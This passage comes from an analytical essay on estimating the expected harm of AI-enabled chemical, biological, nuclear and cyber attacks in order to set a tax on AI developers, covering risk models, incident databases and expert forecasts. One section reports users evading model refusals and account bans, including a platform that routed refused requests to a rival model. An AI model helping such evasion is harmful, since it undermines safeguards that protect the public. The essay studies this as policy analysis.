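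6. A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a value for each factor at random from the range a specialist gave, works out the harm, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results.

In the last step, the computer takes all its values from one specialist at a time. If a specialist is pessimistic about everything, all the values used together are pessimistic, which preserves some of the correlation that a simpler simulation would lose. The result can be a statement such as "we are 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

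The third step was tested by altering three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test used one reviewer and a hacking scenario, where specialists have plenty of experience to compare the numbers with.

Murray and colleagues intend the method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks too, and several of the limitations they list would matter for a weapons tax. In the model, the number of attackers does not rise when attacks become easier, although more people would probably try. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues leave out the usual term for unlisted routes, so the estimates include none of the unimagined events that Carpenter and colleagues worry about. The ranges also cover uncertainty about the average loss rather than the full spread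 of possible losses, which Murray and colleagues expect to understate the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such extremes separately, and for weapons of mass destruction these may be most of what a government wants to price.

### Bands instead of points

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to choose a probability band, typically one that covers a factor of ten, because they do not think anyone can give precise probabilities for rare events with no history. The assessor traces each risk forward from an ability of the AI system to a harm, and backward from a harm to the abilities it would require. Murray and colleagues summarise the likelihood as the probability that the ability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that the misuse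 does harm. A table then combines the likelihood band with a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to give one of ten risk levels.

Paté-Cornell's complaint about labels such as "moderate" does not fully apply here, because each likelihood band has stated odds. Wisakanto and colleagues also deliberately give up depth for coverage, because they consider a mediocre answer to the right question better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

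But bands are too coarse for a tax. Suppose an assessor puts the annual chance of an attack between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the damage between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected loss is then anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million a year. A tiny change in the evidence could also push a developer near the edge of a band into the next one and multiply its bill by ten. Bands work better for deciding which AI systems need a closer look.

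### A figure for hacking

Hacking is not one of the four kinds of weapon, but it shows what the expected-harm formula can do where data are plentiful. Anterola and colleagues want AI companies to adopt common minimum standards for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and they express the companies' differing rules in terms of expected harm.

They start from an estimate, which Righetti co-wrote, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. For one pathway, stealing passwords with fake messages, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion.

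Next they suppose that anyone can pay to use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They assume that this leads to 16 million more attempts at password theft, a 20% increase, and that 12% of these succeed, which adds $19.2 billion a year in losses. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, they assume 5,000 more attempts, a 60% success rate and a loss of $4 million per successful attack, which adds $12 billion. Together, the ten pathways add $67.9 billion a year.

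This is the kind of number a tax authority needs, but Anterola and colleagues say that the inputs are their own priors, meaning their starting beliefs, chosen to illustrate the method. They fitted the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, so one row cannot change without another changing to compensate. Everything scales with the $500 billion, so an error in that figure alone could put the total anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

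About 73% of the total comes from ordinary fraud and common malicious software, and nearly all the rest from skilled attacks on large companies. If none of those skilled attacks succeeded, the total would still be about $50 billion. The calculation counts only additional attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million password thefts from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added fraud and common malware, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

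The 60% success rate shows how hard it is to estimate even one of these numbers reliably. It comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six tries out of ten. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the same probability by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of a ransomware attack, using figures from an earlier expert study, and got 8.4%, a seventh as much. Chance cannot explain the gap, since six successes in ten would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 8.4%. The two methods probably measure different things, because the expert study and the test involved different kinds of attack, and a simulated network is not a real company. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement. Using the lower figure would reduce the $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, a cut of less than a quarter, because so much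 of the total comes from ordinary fraud.

How a company releases its model has a much larger effect. Anterola and colleagues assume that giving the model away would double the harm, to $135.8 billion, and that restricting it to vetted customers would cut it to $0.32 billion. They cite no evidence for these multipliers and present them as targets for auditors to check. A developer could therefore reduce its tax more than two-hundredfold by vetting its customers, although nobody has measured whether vetting reduces the harm by that much.

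They firmly defend only one conclusion, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds across the whole range of estimates for cybercrime's cost, and the more skilled attacks alone would add about $18 billion. The $1 billion threshold comes from a California law, SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, whereas their figure is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes. They acknowledge this mismatch and use the threshold only as a rough marker. A company and a government could both accept "more than $1 billion" and still disagree about whether the bill should be $2 billion or $60 billion.

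### No figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues then apply the same formula to biological weapons but do not produce a figure. They measure harm in casualties instead of dollars and define several levels of attacker, from a novice with some science education to a state programme. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to escaping detection. They give no value for the number of attempts or the harm per attack, and they provide only the structure for the chance of success.

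The chain structure shows where AI's help would matter. Some stages mainly require information, while others require materials, equipment or hands-on laboratory skill. Help with a stage that succeeds with probability p can multiply the chance of the whole attack by at most 1/p. Perfect help could therefore only double that chance if the stage already succeeds half the time, but could multiply it by 100 if the stage succeeds 1% of the time. AI models have improved most at the information stages, where tests can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, but this improvement may have changed the overall risk very little.

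Anterola and colleagues think this reassurance is temporary. Software for biological design and robots for laboratory work are starting to turn practical problems into information problems that AI can help solve. They cite one 2025 paper disputing that hands-on skill is still much of a barrier. None of the work they cite demonstrates a complete attack. An attacker may also have several ways to obtain materials or deliver a weapon, so those stages may protect the public less than a simple product of probabilities suggests.

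The first difficulty is estimating the baseline. Researchers studying hackers can count intrusions and measure losses, then use those data to correct bad estimates. Anterola and colleagues put the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attack gets through every stage, and the casualties are hypothetical. Specialists can still give probabilities and ranges, but they have no data to check them against.

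A good indicator of biological risk from AI models would need to be hard enough that current models do not get near-perfect scores, accepted by researchers outside the company that designed it, and broad enough to cover a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues find none that meets all three conditions, and none of those they review specifically addresses delivery. Trials that compare people working with and without AI come closest to covering the whole chain, but the results are small, uneven and hard for outsiders to repeat.

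Anterola and colleagues offer a specification for a future rule. Specialists would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. Stronger safeguards would apply if at least a tenth of the simulated results showed AI multiplying the chance of success by more than a set factor (they use two as an example), with the help concentrated in the practical stages where attackers now fail. Specialists have not yet produced the estimates for those stages. Anterola and colleagues also leave open whether the stage estimates properly allow for a skilled team doing well at every stage, and whether attackers really have several routes for materials and delivery.

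Their rule would not produce a price even if the estimates were available, because it depends on a ratio. AI could double a chance of 1 in 100 or a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the first doubling might justify an enormous tax while the second might justify almost none. To convert the ratio into dollars, a government would need the number of attempts, the original chance of success and the harm, three quantities that nobody can observe.

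Righetti did supply values for all of these, and his central estimate was 12,000 additional deaths a year. The two works conflict less than they seem to. Righetti shows that informed people can estimate the formula's inputs when asked. Anterola and colleagues add that nobody could prove those estimates wrong, which makes them a weak basis for a tax that a company may contest in court.

### Attackers who respond

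In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with a long event tree, in which experts assigned probabilities to the attackers' decisions as if these were equipment failures. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment in 2008. A central objection was that terrorists watch what defenders do and choose whatever best serves their own aims. The council advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults.

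Suppose attackers make one attempt a year and can choose between two kinds of attack, each of which succeeds half the time. Attack A kills 1,000 people when it succeeds, and attack B kills 800. If an analyst believes attackers choose A 70% of the time, the expected deaths are 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 400, or 470 a year.

The government then considers a defence that would cut A's chance of success to 10%. Attackers who notice the defence will switch to B, so expected deaths will fall only to 400, and the defence will save 70 lives a year. That is a quarter of the 280 that the analyst promised, a figure which assumes that attackers would keep choosing A 70% of the time and expected deaths would fall to 190.

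The mistake can also make a government choose the wrong defence. Suppose the same money could instead cut the chance of success to 35% for both attacks. If attackers' choices were fixed, expected deaths would be 329 a year, compared with 190 under the first defence, so the analyst would advise against it. But attackers who choose the deadlier option would pick A and kill 350 people a year on average, compared with 400 under the first defence, so the government should have spread its money across both attacks.

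The same thing could happen with AI models. If one developer adds safeguards, an attacker can go to a competitor or download an open model. A tax authority that assumed attackers' choices were fixed would give the first developer too large a discount. A visible defence can also persuade people to give up altogether, in which case the safeguard is worth more than the event tree indicates.

Game theorists responded by putting the attacker's choice into the calculation. In the simplest version the defender moves first, the attacker sees the defence and picks the most harmful attack, and the defender plans for this. Formally, the defender looks for the defence d that minimises

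max over attacks a of [expected harm from a, given d].

Gerald Brown, who served on the review committee, and others have built models with a third move, in which the defender limits the damage after the attack. Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2011 that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because attackers act on information the experts lack. They recommended choosing defences that remain effective across a range of attacker beliefs.

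With these models, the analyst no longer has to guess the probability of each attack, but must guess what attackers want and how much they know. A religious sect, a lone poisoner and a government would rank the same attacks differently. Assuming a perfectly informed attacker who always picks the worst option gives something close to an upper limit on the harm, which may be sensible for planning defences but would overcharge a developer. Some analysts also defend the event tree. In 2010 the risk analysts Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and others reviewed the dispute and concluded that no single method was likely to be enough.

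The objection applies most strongly to organised groups and states, which can study defences and switch plans. It applies less to the lone attackers in Righetti's estimate, many of whom can manage at most one kind of attack. An analyst could reasonably use fixed probabilities for them, if these are updated whenever models or safeguards change. But even an amateur can easily switch AI models, so a discount for safeguards should depend on which other models are available to download.

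### Testing a model of attacks that have not happened

For their report, Jackson and colleagues held a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that testing models was one of the least developed parts of the field. Flood insurers can compare their predictions with decades of floods, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI misuse, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of modelling it.

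Even the existing data are hard to use. Damage estimates for the same kind of incident can differ widely between reports, and investigators often cannot tell how much an AI system contributed. As attackers start to use AI routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

Modellers can partly check a model without data from a catastrophe. They can vary each input and see how much the result changes. If a plausible change in one number turns a $10 million tax into a $10 billion tax, the government knows what to study next and that it should not trust the tax yet. Modellers can also test single parts of the model, for example by comparing the predicted improvement at one stage with the result of a randomised trial. Neither check shows that the whole chain is right, because a model that leaves out a route to an attack could pass both.

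The workshop's participants also worried that risk models go out of date. A typical model describes one attack against one set of defences, but attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within days. Analysts could build these reactions into the model, but they would then have to guess more numbers. Most participants preferred to update models after important changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI system, rather than only on fixed dates. A tax based on such a model would have to change too, so a developer releasing a product could not be sure what rate it would pay a year later.

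Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement that the field should use several risk models side by side, as climate scientists do. Similar answers from models with different assumptions are somewhat reassuring, but models that use the same experts' guesses may agree only because of those guesses. When the answers differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter most.

Models can also produce very different totals but rank safeguards in the same order. One might estimate the annual damage at $1 billion and another at $50 billion, while both show safeguard A preventing more harm than B, and B more than C. Jackson and colleagues think a consistent ranking may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. A government could use the ranking to justify a larger discount for A than for B, but not to set the starting rate.

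## How likely an attack is: the historical record and expert judgment

The starting rate of a weapons tax depends first on how often people attack, which several groups of researchers have tried to count. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of CBRN events caused by non-state actors. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, found 565 events in it from 1990 to 2020, or about 18 a year, which killed 980 people and injured 7,649 in total.

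| Kind of weapon | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The events and deaths for each kind of weapon add up to more than the totals because some events involved more than one kind. Chemicals account for nearly all the deaths. All the events together killed fewer than 1,000 people in 31 years, so no single event killed that many. By comparison, the hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people without any such weapon.

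### What counts as an attack

Many of the 565 events were not attacks in the ordinary sense. START includes plans and threats, and it records the weapon people intended to use even if they ended up with something else. This is why the list contains 18 nuclear events even though none involved a nuclear explosion. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* similarly includes failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" among its 517 events from 1990 to 2016.

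The geography also depends on the source. In the data Tin and colleagues used, the United States has the most events (118), ahead of Russia (49) and Iraq (43). They warn that public sources may miss events in countries where the press is weak or restricted. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) used START's Global Terrorism Database instead and found that half of all chemical incidents occurred in South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. It counted 353 incidents in 52 years, about 7 a year, which is half the annual rate in the other database.

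Counts of biological incidents differ even more. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, and mentions estimates of biological crime and terrorism from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Tin and colleagues found 123 events, or about 4 a year. These differences matter less if an analyst takes both the number of attempts and the success rate from the same list, because a list full of hoaxes and abandoned plots also has a very low success rate. But an analyst who multiplied the attempts on a broad list by the success rate on a narrow one could easily overcharge developers tenfold.

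Most of these databases also leave out people with no political or religious motive. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* (Binder, 2025) describes a separate database of criminals, who often use the same agents as terrorists and sometimes intend to harm the public. START (2025) found that criminals can mount attacks at least as sophisticated as those of ideological groups. It also found that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and confined to criminal cases involving insiders. A tax authority should probably count criminals, since a death harms the public equally regardless of the killer's motive.

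The starting date can change the number of injuries counted. The table above, which begins in 1990, shows 59 people injured in biological attacks. A search of the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2019 found only 33 biological attacks, but these injured 806 people. Most of the difference comes from 1984, when members of a religious group made 751 people ill in an Oregon town.

### Tokyo and the anthrax letters

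Casualties are hard to count even after long investigations, as one of the two best-known cases shows. In March 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. They killed 13 people, or 14 counting a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. About 5,500 people went to hospital.

START's data cannot count as injured all 5,500 people who went to hospital after the Tokyo attack. According to Tin and colleagues, Iraq had the highest average, about 47 injuries per event, so the data cannot have recorded more than about 1,900 injuries for Japan's 40 events, including Tokyo. Either count is defensible, because most of the people who went to hospital had few or no signs of poisoning. But an economist valuing the injuries would get a total at least about three times as high using 5,500 as using START's count.

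Aum was rich, employed trained chemists and had killed people with a chemical weapon in another city the year before. An analyst could find it reassuring that a group with these advantages killed only 13 people in a crowded subway. The two attacks also show that one determined group can cause several events, so statistical methods that treat each attack as independent will overstate how much can be learned from the record.

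In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The attack was the only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in which anyone died. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports 17 people infected, while most accounts report 22, of whom 17 survived. The FBI blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before any trial. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in the record came from an expert with years of access to a specialised laboratory, not from the kind of novice AI developers worry about most.

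### What 30 quiet years can show

The past 30 years have had no mass-casualty event, defined here as an attack in which a non-state group kills at least 1,000 people with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Dividing zero events by 30 years gives a rate of zero, the mistake Carpenter and colleagues warned about.

A better approach is to ask how high the annual chance could be before 30 years without an event became surprising. If the chance is p each year and the years are independent, the probability of no event in 30 years is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore 9.5% a year, or about 10% by the "rule of three", a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of years. For an attack that would cost $10 billion, the record counts only against expected losses much above $1 billion a year.

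A Bayesian can turn the same record into an average, but has to start with some view of which rates are plausible. If the attacks arrive at a rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in 30 years is e^(−30λ). One standard prior treats all values of λ as equally likely. Another, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to low rates, in proportion to 1/√λ. After the update, the average rate is

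(number of attacks seen + a) / years observed,

where a is 1 for the first prior and ½ for the second. With no attacks in 30 years, the averages are 3.3% and 1.7% a year. The $10 billion attack then has an expected loss of $333 million a year under one prior and $167 million under the other.

A third analyst might assume that the rate is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range from 1 in a million up to 1, so that a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The average is then 0.34%, or $34 million a year. All three analysts have the same data, so the tenfold difference between the highest and lowest figures comes entirely from what they assumed before looking at it.

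They could also argue about which years to include. If they started in 1945, they would have about 80 years without such an attack, and the first two averages would fall to about 1.3% and 0.6%. But an attacker in 1950 could not order synthetic DNA or look anything up online, so those early years may be little help in predicting the next ten.

The calculation also assumes a steady rate, but smaller attacks suggest otherwise. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that chemical incidents rose to 32 in 2016 and then fell to between 3 and 5 a year by 2020 and 2021, a fall they could not explain. Nearly half of all chemical incidents in the Middle East and North Africa happened in 2016 and 2017. If mass-casualty attacks also depend on particular wars and groups, a quiet period may end abruptly when a new group appears.

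If AI doubled the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1% to 2%, the expected loss from the $10 billion attack would rise by $100 million a year. The chance of getting through the next 30 years without an attack would fall from 74% to 55%, so it would still be more likely than not that no attack occurs. At the higher rate, an observer would need about 148 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

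Even an attack would not prove that the risk had doubled. Someone who gave the doubling a 50% chance and then saw an attack the next year should raise that estimate only to 67%, because an attack is only twice as likely with the doubling as without it. A government that insisted on proof from the casualty record would therefore charge developers nothing for decades.

### What AI developers can see

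START suggests that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. Plots are also more common, and AI companies might see some of them early. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people used its Claude models for work that could support developing biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no earlier disclosure like it by a private company.

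The five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, so the cases do not count as attempted attacks. Several of the scientists worked on state-backed projects, with stated aims such as developing painkillers or understanding a virus better. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody with a biological weapon. START would probably leave all five cases out of its database, which requires some planned or threatened violence and excludes operations under a state's control.

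Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not say how many of the rest were dangerous. Multiplying 35 by twelve would not give the annual number of attempts, because the search covered only one kind of user and many projects probably continue from one month to the next.

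A count of blocked requests would not solve this. Suppose 10 million conversations a month touch on biology, and 10 of them come from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others will produce about 10,000 flags, nearly all false. If the developer changes the filter so that it wrongly flags twice as many innocent conversations, the number of flags will roughly double with no change in the number of attackers. In two of Anthropic's five cases, the filter also let most of the work through by design, because it targets help for novices with known weapons and these researchers were experts working on new toxins.

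Determined users are also hard to count. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind one platform for life scientists, its operator returned within days and soon used new identities. For requests that Claude would refuse, the platform automatically switched to a competitor's model. One research project can therefore look like dozens of accounts at one company, appear again in another company's figures, or disappear from company figures if the user downloads an open model.

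The cases are good evidence that trained scientists, some connected to military institutes, want these models enough to evade the controls. They also support the earlier point that a safeguard at one company may move users to another. However, Anthropic says that they are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". If a government taxed developers on the number of suspicious projects they reported, developers could avoid the tax most cheaply by no longer looking for such projects.

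### Ways of asking experts

Because there have been few attacks and the warnings are ambiguous, most estimates of the probability come from specialists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Such answers are not enough to estimate the probability, because someone who expects a 5% increase and someone who expects a fiftyfold increase could both have said yes.

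Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from specialists. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately and give their reasons. The organisers then circulate the answers and reasons without names, and everyone may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. However, some people may move toward the middle only because it is the middle, so agreement in the last round does not prove that the group has learned anything.

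The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group discussion. Each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The group then compares and discusses the answers, largely to check that everyone understood the question the same way. In estimates of weapons attacks, the discussion could easily reveal that one expert was counting hoaxes and another only attacks that kill. The experts then estimate again in private, and the organisers average the results without asking anyone to agree.

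Roger Cooke's method for combining expert estimates gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. Suppose each expert gives ten ranges, each of which should have a 90% chance of containing the true answer. If expert A's ranges contain nine of the answers and expert B's contain four, B will have almost no influence on the final estimate, however eminent B is. Among experts whose ranges are about equally reliable, those with narrower ranges count for more. The method works best when the test questions closely resemble the real one. Nobody has a set of known answers about mass-casualty attacks, so the organisers would have to ask about something else, such as laboratory accidents or small poisonings.

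They would then have to combine the experts' answers, and the method they use can affect a tax more than the choice of experts. For example, one expert might put the annual chance of a $10 billion attack at 1 in 10, while four others put it at 1 in 10,000.

| Way of combining | Combined annual chance | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 2% | $200 million |
| Average the odds | 0.04% | $4 million |
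| Take the median | 0.01% | $1 million |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. To average them, an analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. One extreme answer has much less influence on this average than on an ordinary one.

Averaging the probabilities is correct if the government thinks that exactly one of the five experts is right and that each is equally likely to be right. The lone pessimist then has a 1-in-5 chance of being right about a very large loss, and a tax equal to the expected loss has to include that chance. Averaging the odds makes more sense if all five are estimating the same thing with random errors, and it has often done better on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the two methods give results that differ by a factor of 200, finding out what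 the pessimist knows would be more useful than arguing about the formula.

Some analysts, including Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, have tried using language models to simulate experts. The models are cheap and can answer thousands of questions in a day. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of a human crowd on 31 tournament questions. But the models were trained on much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If the errors of 100 simulated experts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.25 independent experts would. A tax authority would also need to check who built the simulated experts, because the companies with the best models would have to pay the tax.

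### Three recent panels

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when specialists assumed that language models had reached several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

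Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, this time for an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Individual forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the panel gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. The question also covered accidental releases from laboratories, so only part of the 0.3% belongs in a calculation about attacks.

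The Institute's own testing found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, which met one of the conditions for the first panel's 1.5%. The second panel answered later that year and still gave a median of 0.3%. The two figures are compatible, because the panels had different members and the higher figure assumed several abilities at once. But the gap suggests that a government should be careful about writing a conditional forecast into law, because experts may judge the risk differently once the condition has come true.

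A bigger problem is that both figures are medians, while a tax should be based on the average. If every member of the second panel were equally likely to be right, the average would be at least 0.33%, because a quarter of them answered 1% or more. If that quarter averaged 5%, the overall average would be at least 1.3%, more than four times the median. The published quartiles are not detailed enough to show which is closer.

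The third panel was much larger, and its estimates were much more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the following five years. Press accounts correctly reported that the panel gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk.

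| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |

Spread evenly over five years, 12% is about 2.5% a year and 21% about 4.6%, compared with 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline. Different definitions explain some of the gap. Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Their weapons category includes hacking, autonomous weapons and explosives as well as CBRN weapons, so a wave of cybercrime that killed nobody could qualify on cost alone. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already did more damage than that each year.

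So the 12% is not an estimate of the chance of a CBRN attack, and one can't be derived from the study. The study's assumption about mitigation is also vague. The experts were told only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", so each could have imagined different policies.

The panel's selection may also have raised the estimates. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and some experts had nominated themselves for the study. People who choose to specialise in a danger may overrate it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the estimates as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the estimates. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Treating these risks as independent would give an 85% chance of at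 least one catastrophe within five years, but a single disaster could fall into several categories, and the panel never estimated the combined chance.

### Checking forecasts of rare attacks

In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in security and weapons proliferation, whose forecasts can now be checked against events. On average they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The averages were about 40% for a radiological attack, a third for a major biological attack and 30% for a major chemical attack. Lugar's report put the chance of at least one of the four at up to 70%.

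By 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, no radiological attack of any size and no major biological attack. But a nerve-agent attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people in 2013, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army. The 70% forecast came true only if attacks by states count as well as terrorism.

Even if the nuclear, radiological and biological forecasts had all been exactly right and the events independent, there was about a 29% chance that none of the three would happen in ten years. Their absence makes the forecasts look doubtful, and the specialists may have greatly exaggerated the risk, but ten years is far too short a period to refute the forecasts.

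Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events to which they give a 10% chance happen. This is easy to check for rain. Checking forecasts of 0.3% would require about 1,000 separate events given that chance, of which about three should happen.

The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, is little help in judging forecasts of rare events. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0, so lower scores are better. If no attack happens, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009. The second forecast would have led to a tax ten times as high, but it scores less than 0.001 worse. Lowering a forecast from 50% to 40% for something that does not happen improves the score by 0.09, about 100 times as much. Forecasters can therefore earn excellent records without showing that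 they can tell a 0.3% risk from a 3% risk.

Parry and colleagues' panel provides a partial test of whether skill carries over. Before estimating the outbreak risk, its members predicted the results of a trial in which novices tried three laboratory tasks with or without the help of language models. The median forecasts were that 27% would complete all three tasks with the models and 12% without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 16% and 8%, while virologists did worst, with 40% and 30%. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues found the ranking of the three groups robust.

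The forecasters who were most accurate on checkable questions agreed only slightly more closely than the whole group about outbreaks. The 15 most accurate had a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. They should have agreed more closely if accuracy on checkable questions led people to the right answer on rare events. Weighting the experts by performance, as Cooke recommends, would have lowered the estimate by less than half.

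After learning the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of forecasts also narrowed. The forecasters may have learned from the results, but they had also seen each other's answers, so some of the narrowing may be conformity.

Defenders of elicitation can reply that a government can learn from a forecast even if it doesn't trust the number, because experts also give reasons that other people can test. If virologists expect AI to help novices because they think laboratory work is mostly following instructions, a trial can test that belief. The panel's forecast of the trial was badly wrong, but anyone who had relied on its reasoning now knows which part to revise.

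Experts' rankings of risks are harder to defend than the reasons they give. The specialists in the Lugar survey thought a radiological attack the most likely of the four types of attack, but radiological events have killed nobody in START's data, while chemical weapons account for most of the events and nearly all the deaths. In the 272-expert study, weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top both by severity and among experts' main concerns, but overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among concerns and twentieth by severity.

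Comparisons between one person's forecasts are probably more reliable than the forecasts themselves, because a habit of exaggerating affects both. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a later trial in which models raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, and the median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A forecaster who exaggerated both figures by the same factor would still be right that the risk roughly doubles. This comparison helps a government decide whether a new ability is worth worrying about. But the government cannot use it to set the amount of a tax, and the same is true of the ratio in Anterola and colleagues' rule for biology.

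## How much an AI model adds to the risk

Even a perfect forecast of the total risk would not show what any one developer owes. For that, a tax authority needs the model's marginal contribution, which is the expected loss with the model minus the expected loss without it, with everything else unchanged. If L is the expected loss per year and S is the set of other tools that attackers can use,

marginal contribution of model m = L(S and m) − L(S).

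How much a new model adds to the risk depends heavily on what belongs in S. Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion and a new model brings its annual probability to 0.40%, so the expected loss is $40 million a year.

| What attackers could use without the new model | Annual chance of attack | Expected loss | New model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, but no internet | 0.10% | $10 million | $30 million |
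| A search engine as well | 0.20% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Last year's AI models as well | 0.28% | $28 million | $12 million |
| Rival models on sale today as well | 0.39% | $39 million | $1 million |

The model is the same in every row, but the tax could be $30 million or $1 million.

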